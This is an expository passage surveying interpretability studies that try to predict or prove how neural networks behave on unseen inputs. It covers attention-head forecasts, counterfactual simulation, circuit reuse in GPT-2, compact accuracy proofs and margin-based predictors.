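A network that makes no mistakes on familiar data may have learned any of several rules that agree on those data. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) used attention patterns to try to tell which rule a network had learned. (This is not the Li who wrote *THEIA*.) They trained 270 small Transformers to judge strings of parentheses. The valid training strings were properly nested, such as "(())", and the invalid ones had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. A network could therefore succeed by checking the nesting or just by counting. The two rules disagree about new strings such as "())(", which has two of each but closes a parenthesis too early.

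All the networks got at least 99% of familiar strings right, but they differed widely on new ones. Sixty-six accepted every new string, as the counting rule implies, and 28 rejected at least 90% of them, as the nesting rule implies. Changing only the random initialization or the order of the training data sometimes shifted the share of new strings a network rejected by more than 90 percentage points.

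Li and colleagues predicted that a network would follow the nesting rule if it had a "hierarchical" attention head, which they identified by the positions it attends to at the end of familiar strings. In "())(", closing parentheses outnumber opening ones only at the third symbol. A head is hierarchical if it separates positions like this from all the others, by giving them either more attention or less, in at least 80% of the relevant strings. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head did mostly reject the new strings. However, 32% of the networks that mostly rejected them had no such head. The 96% is also less impressive than it looks, because few of the two-layer networks leaned towards counting in the first place.

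A second test used 79 language models that turn statements into questions. The grammatical rule is to move the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, so "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" becomes "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" A model that moves the first auxiliary instead starts the question with "Doesn't". Both rules worked in training, where the first auxiliary always belonged to the main clause. The researchers predicted that a model would follow the grammatical rule if one of its early attention heads attended strongly to the main clause's auxiliary in familiar statements.

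Fifty-nine models had such a head. The reported precision of 76% and recall of 85% imply that about 45 of them followed the grammatical rule, as did about 8 of the other 20. The forecast was right for about 72% of the models, while predicting the grammatical rule every time would have been right for 67%. The gain may be small because a head that just attends to the first auxiliary would pass the same test, since in familiar statements the first auxiliary is also the one the grammatical rule picks.

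Li and colleagues also compared the heads with other ways to make the forecast. Each score below is the chance that a network following the nesting (or grammatical) rule ranks above one that doesn't, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Basis of the forecast | Parentheses, random split | Parentheses, new training settings | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
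| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 | – |

The training settings (number of layers, number of heads, and strength of a penalty on large weights) gave the best forecasts when similar networks were available for comparison. When the comparison group had no networks with the same combination of number of layers and penalty strength, the settings were almost useless, but the internals still helped.

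This shows that a network's internals contain information about its behaviour on new inputs, but not that a person has to understand the internals to use that information. The five statistics, such as the largest attention weight, are not based on nesting, yet they did about as well as the interpretable head. Anyone who knows enough to look for heads that detect early closings could also just test the network on "())(". Forecasts from internals would be more useful where nobody knows which inputs to test.

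### A pattern that predicts a rule but may work against it

If the hierarchical heads carry out the nesting rule, disabling them should weaken it. Li and colleagues tested this by making every head attend equally to all earlier positions. This weakened the rule, as expected, in networks with heads that had attended to the early closings in new strings, but strengthened it in networks with heads that had attended to the other positions. The second kind of head interferes with the nesting rule, even though it is just as strongly associated with nesting.

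This result is limited because it depends on sorting the heads by their behaviour on the new strings, which a forecaster wouldn't have seen. A quarter of the heads that looked like the second kind on familiar strings switched to attending to early closings on new ones. When Li and colleagues instead sorted the heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, disabling attention tended to weaken the nesting rule in networks with either kind. In the question task, disabling the relevant heads changed the results by less than one percentage point.

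The experiment also exposes a weakness of ablation. Disabling attention reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but often had large effects on new ones, and the two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). A part that looks unnecessary on familiar data may therefore matter a lot on new data. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in a language model, where a feature linked to refusing requests in chat-formatted text did not carry over to ordinary web text. Lee and colleagues argue that claims about a network's internals should have to predict its failures on new inputs.

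### Forecasting whether a single answer is right

Researchers can also make predictions about single answers instead of a whole network. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, ran Llama-3-8B-Instruct on new inputs and predicted which of its answers were correct. They mainly used tasks for which earlier research had traced at least part of how the model computes its answers.

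One task is to complete sentences such as "When Ann and Bob went to the park, Bob gave a ball to". The answer is Ann, and the key intermediate variable is the position of the right name, in this case "first". Huang and colleagues used a search procedure to find the directions in the model's activity that carry this variable, and stored them as the rows of a matrix $Q$. Their main method, counterfactual simulation, works as follows:

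1. Run the model on the new sentence and record its activity, $r_{\text{new}}$.
2. Run it on a familiar sentence that it is known to complete correctly, such as one that mentions Tom and then Sue, where the answer is Sue. Record that activity as $r_{\text{old}}$.
3. Replace only the part of the familiar run that carries the position:

$$r = (I - Q^\top Q)\, r_{\text{old}} + Q^\top Q\, r_{\text{new}}$$

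4. Let the model finish the familiar sentence. If it had worked out "first" for the new sentence, it should now answer Tom instead of Sue.
5. Repeat this with other familiar sentences. The share of expected answers is the forecast.

If 19 out of 20 familiar sentences switch as expected, the model's answer to the new sentence is probably right. If only 11 switch, the model probably didn't use its normal method. When the expected position comes from the new sentence, the tester already knows the right answer and could simply compare it with the model's. The test is more useful when the expected position comes from the model's own answer, because it then checks whether the model reached that answer in the usual way.

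The other method, value probing, takes less work. It trains a linear classifier on familiar sentences to tell "first" from "second", and uses the classifier's confidence on the new sentence as the forecast. A probability of 0.98 for either position suggests a correct answer, while 0.55 suggests that the model has not clearly computed either position. But if the model has computed the wrong position and the classifier detects it with high confidence, value probing will still forecast a correct answer.

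The table compares these methods with two baselines on some of the tests. One is the model's confidence in its own answer, and the other is a probe trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's activity at the end of the prompt. As before, guessing would score 0.5.

| Task and change | Model's confidence | Probe | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
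| Completing a sentence, names from another language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Checking a price range, new currency format | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Recalling facts, new examples in the prompt | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Multiple-choice questions, distracting text added | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Following an instruction, prompt reworded | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

The confidence column shows the best of four versions for each test, which slightly overstates this baseline's performance. Counterfactual simulation came first in eight of the ten tests with changed inputs. Its advantage was largest where researchers understood the model's method well, and small on multiple-choice questions, where they knew only the general structure. Here, a better causal explanation led to better forecasts. However, the tests changed languages, formats and wording, and did not systematically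 hold out combinations of familiar parts.

Huang and colleagues conclude that only features the model uses can reliably predict whether it will succeed. Some heads in the parentheses experiment predicted a rule that they worked against, but this need not contradict that conclusion, because the two studies make different comparisons. Li and colleagues compared many networks, and networks that follow a rule can share a pattern that doesn't help them follow it. Huang and colleagues compared many inputs to a single model. Success on one input depends on whether the model has computed what it needs, and an unused by-product gives little information about that.

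### A GPT-2 circuit that works where its explanation fails

Researchers had earlier traced how GPT-2 small, an older language model, handles the same kind of sentence. Their explanation was that the model finds all the names, removes any that occur twice, and outputs the one that remains. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this explanation by adding a sentence such as "Mary was happy" in the middle of the prompt. Both names then occur twice, so the three steps leave no name to output. In a harder version, the correct name occurs three times.

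The model still usually preferred the correct name. The table shows how much higher the correct name scored than the wrong one, on average. A lead of 2.12 gives the correct name a probability of about 89% if only these two names are possible.

| Prompt | Full model | Original circuit alone | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct name once | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| Correct name twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
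| Correct name three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The isolated circuit does better than the full model on the harder prompts, but Nainani and colleagues found that this was an artefact of the test. To isolate the circuit, researchers replace the activity on every path outside it with an average. On these prompts, that removes the signal that the correct name is also repeated. The circuit receives only the signal that the wrong name is repeated, so it suppresses that name and appears to solve the problem.

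The full model does reuse the circuit on the harder prompts, though. In the circuits behind those prompts, Nainani and colleagues found the same 26 components and all 110 original connections, plus 10 or 20 new connections that carry the repetitions of the correct name. The circuit therefore generalised further than its three-step explanation, which summarised the original prompts well but was a poor guide to new ones. One head seems to help choose between the repeated names by attending mainly to whichever came first, which may be why the model does better when the correct name comes first.

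### One addition circuit for numbers and variables

The GPT-2 study used an already trained model, so it could not control which combinations the model had seen in training. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) controlled this by training their own two-layer Transformer on problems such as "b = 17, a = 42, b + 19", where the answer is the sum modulo 59. Some problems had two plain numbers, and others had one or two variables. They left out about 30% of the number pairs in every form, so if 1 + 3 was missing, "c = 3, 1 + c" was missing too. Some variables also appeared on only one side of the plus sign.

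The trained network got 99.4% of problems with missing number pairs right, and 99.6% of those with variables in new positions. It works in three steps:

1. In the first layer, each assigned number attends to the variable just before it, so 17 gets the label "b". The equals sign collects the labels of whatever is to be added.
2. In the second layer, the equals sign attends to the numbers with matching labels and copies them.
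3. An MLP adds the copied numbers, using waves that repeat every 59.

Plain numbers don't require the search for a matching label, but the adder receives almost the same vector for "17 + 19" as for "b + 19" with b = 17. When Exoo and colleagues ran the adder by itself on all $59^2 = 3{,}481$ pairs of numbers, it made two mistakes, an accuracy of 99.94%.

The networks that Csordás and colleagues studied learned addition twice because the two sums had separate inputs and outputs. But in the network that Exoo and colleagues studied, attention brings all the numbers to one position, where a single circuit can add them. This supports the idea that attention helps networks reuse circuits, although the two tasks are quite different and Exoo and colleagues did not train a network without attention.

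A reusable addition circuit was not enough for the network to handle every new combination. The network learned to add plain numbers within the first 5,000 training steps and to look up most variables soon afterwards. But around step 14,500 it still failed completely when one variable was on the unfamiliar side of the plus sign. The adder already worked, but the attention heads did not pass it the right number. They learned to over roughly the next 1,500 steps. Someone who had inspected only the adder before then would have overestimated the network's accuracy.

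The network also needed training on at least about a quarter of the number pairs to handle the rest, and on about one two-variable problem for every five with plain numbers. With less data, the same architecture failed. The detailed analysis covers one training run, but a second run showed similar jumps in accuracy, though a different variable caused trouble.

*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) links readable parts to new combinations in image networks. The networks it tested lost between 27% and 95% of their accuracy on unseen combinations. More training images alone did not solve this, but more varied ones helped. The paper also proves that generalisation can be perfect if the representation of a combination is the sum of one vector per part. To see why, suppose that a network represents a blue square as $u_{\text{blue}} + v_{\text{square}}$. Then three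 familiar combinations determine the fourth:

$$z(\text{blue square}) = z(\text{blue circle}) + z(\text{red square}) - z(\text{red circle})$$

Two combinations for each colour and each shape can be enough, which is 20 out of 100 combinations when there are ten of each. A representation like this is also easy to read, because each part has its own direction. The same structure thus helps with both inspection and new combinations, though Lippl and Stachenfeld's addition example shows that it doesn't guarantee correct answers.

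### Proving a minimum accuracy

Unlike a forecast, a proof guarantees its result. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small Transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each network has one layer, one attention head and no MLP. Their average accuracy is 99.92%. There are only $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so the networks can be run on all of them to check what any shorter proof has missed.

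The networks attend more to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. When a number rises by 1, its attention weight grows by a factor of about 3.4 on average. Copying a number gives it a lead of about 22 points over other answers. For the input 7, 20, 21, 3, the head gives 21 about 77% of its attention and 20 about 23%, so 21 leads by roughly $22 \times (0.77 - 0.23) \approx 12$ points. For 20, 20, 21, 20, the three 20s together get 47% and 21 gets 53%, so 21 leads by only about 1.5 points.

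This description leaves out small effects, such as the order of the numbers. Removing the effect of order on attention hardly changes average accuracy, so an ordinary ablation would suggest ignoring it. A proof has to assume instead that everything unexplained does as much harm as it can. Let $m(x)$ be the explained lead of the right answer on input $x$, which is the decision margin the network would have without the unexplained part. If the unexplained part can reduce this lead by at most $\rho$, then

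$$\text{accuracy} \ge \text{share of inputs with } m(x) > \rho$$

Suppose $\rho$ is 5 points. The proof can then count the first example, with its lead of 12, as correct. It can't count the second, even though the network may well get that one right too.

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 versions of the proof that use the explanation to different degrees. The last column below shows how many numbers it would still take to describe the network's behaviour, given what the proof assumes about the network's structure.

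| Proof | Operations (approximate) | Accuracy proved, % | Numbers left unexplained (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92 | 1 billion |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3 | 16,000 |
| Use most of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2 | 8,000 |
| The same, with a cruder treatment of sums | 2 million | 34.9 | 8,000 |
| The same as the third, with a crude approximation of one path | 2 million | 0.0003 | 8,000 |

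The second proof relies on attention taking a weighted average. To cover the input 5, 20, 40, 12, it checks simpler inputs that keep the largest number, 40, and the last number, 12, and fill the other places with copies of numbers from the original. If neither 5 nor 20 alone can make the answer wrong, a mixture of them can't either. Checking only the simpler inputs cuts the number of operations by a factor of about 4 million and still proves most of the accuracy.

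The third proof also uses the finding that attention depends mainly on the size of a number. It treats all numbers well below the largest as one case and assumes the most harmful of them. It needs about a sixteenth as many operations as the second proof, but the accuracy it proves is 25 percentage points lower.

The third and fourth proofs differ in how they treat sums. Suppose one part of a network contributes +5 when the last number is odd and −5 when it is even, while another part does the opposite. The total is always 0. A proof that takes the worst case for each part separately gets −10, which would require the last number to be both odd and even. Keeping track of what the two parts have in common avoids this, and in the real networks it doubled the accuracy that could be proved.

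These guarantees cover every combination of four numbers, including any left out of training. But they are averages, so they are weaker for rare combinations. In the worst case, all the errors would fall on the new inputs. A guarantee of 95.3% overall would then imply at least 90.6% accuracy on new inputs if they made up half of all inputs, but only at least 6% if they made up 5%. The proofs also don't cover longer lists or larger numbers.

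### Why better explanations give better bounds

Several of the short proofs replace a matrix that determines the attention scores with its most important direction and treat the rest as worst-case noise. This direction dominates more in some of the 151 networks than in others. Where it dominates more, the simplification is more faithful, so the same proof leaves a smaller $\rho$ and proves a higher accuracy without being longer.

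Gross and colleagues checked this and found that the main direction was, on average, about 620 times as strong as the next one. For the kind of proof with the clearest trend, their fitted line predicts that the proof recovers about 54% of a network's true accuracy when this ratio is 490, and about 59% when it is 750. The ratio explains 41% of the variation between networks. The effect is modest, but it means researchers can use the strength of a proof to grade an explanation without relying on how convincing the explanation sounds.

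The unexplained parts become a bigger problem when several of them combine. The attention matrix is a product of smaller matrices. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of these separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proof guaranteed nothing useful. For example, if four factors can each be wrong by 10%, their product can be too large by $1.1^4 - 1 \approx 46\%$, although independent random errors would typically give about 20%. With 20 factors, the worst case is 573% and the typical error about 45%. Unless we can explain why the errors partly cancel, a proof has to allow for the worst case. Gross and colleagues suspect that many networks have no short explanation for this, which would make it very hard to prove useful guarantees about large models.

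Discrete codes could help, because snapping values to a fixed set removes small errors before they can combine. This is partly why Rodionov and Prokhorenkova could verify their graph networks for graphs of any size.

Later work has extended compact proofs to other small tasks. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), researchers have obtained useful bounds for Transformers that do modular addition and more general group operations (sets of operations that can be combined and undone). More detailed explanations again gave better bounds. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for grading explanations because they reward both accuracy and simplicity. The main obstacle is that people have had to write the proofs by hand. The 2026 paper suggests instead deriving them from a crosscoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity down into a learned dictionary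 of features.

### Bounds and margins that nobody has to interpret

Some measures of a network's internals or responses are related to accuracy without requiring a person to understand the network. Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2020), in *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability*, consider explanations that imitate a network near one input with a simple function, such as a straight line. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they prove that

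$$\text{test error} \lesssim \text{training error} + \text{explanation error} + \rho_S R$$

The explanation error measures how poorly the simple functions from nearby inputs match the network. $R$ measures how flexible the simple functions are, and shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ with $n$ training examples. The factor $\rho_S$ depends on how much the neighbourhoods overlap. It is 1 if they all coincide and $\sqrt{n}$ if they are all separate.

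With 10,000 examples, $R$ is about 0.01, ignoring constants. In a simple case where each neighbourhood covers 1% of the data, $\rho_S$ is 10 and the last term is 0.1. If every example needs its own neighbourhood, $\rho_S$ is 100 and the term is 1, and more data doesn't shrink it. One large neighbourhood would make the term tiny, but then a single line would have to approximate the whole network. A network that is easy to approximate over wide regions therefore gets a better guarantee, probably because it computes something simple, which the explanations only reveal. The theorem also assumes that the test data come from the same source as the training data, so it gives no guarantee for held-out combinations.

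Margins have a mixed record as predictors. Many studies measure how much an input must change before the network's answer changes. A common approximation divides the decision margin by how quickly it changes with the input:

$$d(x) \approx \frac{f_i(x) - f_j(x)}{\|\nabla f_i(x) - \nabla f_j(x)\|}$$

Here $f_i$ is the score of the right answer and $f_j$ is the score of a rival answer. Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2023), in *Input margins can predict generalization too*, used margins to rank image networks by test accuracy, in eight groups from a collection of 550. A rank correlation of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0 means no relation.

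| Where the margin is measured | Average correlation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input image, any direction | 0.24 | −0.14 | 0.68 |
| First hidden layer | 0.51 | −0.07 | 0.80 |
| All hidden layers | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.83 |
| Input image, main directions only | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.87 |

A margin with a correlation of 0.24 ranks about 62% of pairs of networks correctly, and one with a correlation of 0.66 ranks about 83% correctly. The last method considers only the three to eight directions in which the training images vary most. This excludes changes that would hardly ever occur in real images, such as altering border pixels that are always black. Even with this method, the relation between margin and accuracy often differed between networks of different depths. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (Mouton, 2024) concludes that margins are related to generalisation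 in some circumstances but not others. That work also concerns test data similar to the training data, not new combinations.

### Knowing how a network generalises and making it generalise better

These forecasts and proofs don't change the network, so its generalisation gap stays the same. They can improve results only if a person acts on them, for example by choosing between networks or answers. In the question task, picking a model with the relevant head would raise the chance of getting one that follows the grammatical rule from about 67% to 76%. A user of counterfactual simulation could discard answers that are probably wrong. Either gain could be lost if the forecast were poor.

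These studies also provide almost no evidence about which architecture's accuracy is easiest to predict or prove. Li and colleagues came closest to a comparison in an additional experiment, where they trained recurrent networks without attention on the parentheses task. All of these networks rejected more than 60% of the new strings, while many Transformers accepted every one. The recurrent networks were therefore more consistent, but they also had more weights, and the training data did not determine which rule was correct. The experiment compared only how the two designs behaved, not how well their internals predict that behaviour.

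The other studies each cover a narrow range of designs. Huang and colleagues used models from the Llama family, and Exoo and colleagues used a single small Transformer. Mouton's research used image classifiers without attention, and the 2024 work left out residual image networks because they needed too much computing power. The proofs for the largest-number task use special properties of attention, such as its weighted averages and the separation between which positions a head attends to and what it copies. That suggests attention can make proofs easier, but nobody has tried to write equally short proofs for a modular or residual network trained on the same task.

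The chain experiment with THEIA would be a good place to make the comparison, because its residual networks varied so much between runs. Researchers could inspect networks of each design on short chains, forecast which runs will fail at 500 steps, and see which design allows the best forecasts. Those forecasts would need to beat ones made by simply counting errors on short chains. A network that makes 20 errors per million steps, roughly the limit for 99% accuracy at 500 steps, gets about one in 10,000 five-step chains wrong. Researchers can easily generate enough synthetic chains to measure that rate without looking inside the network.
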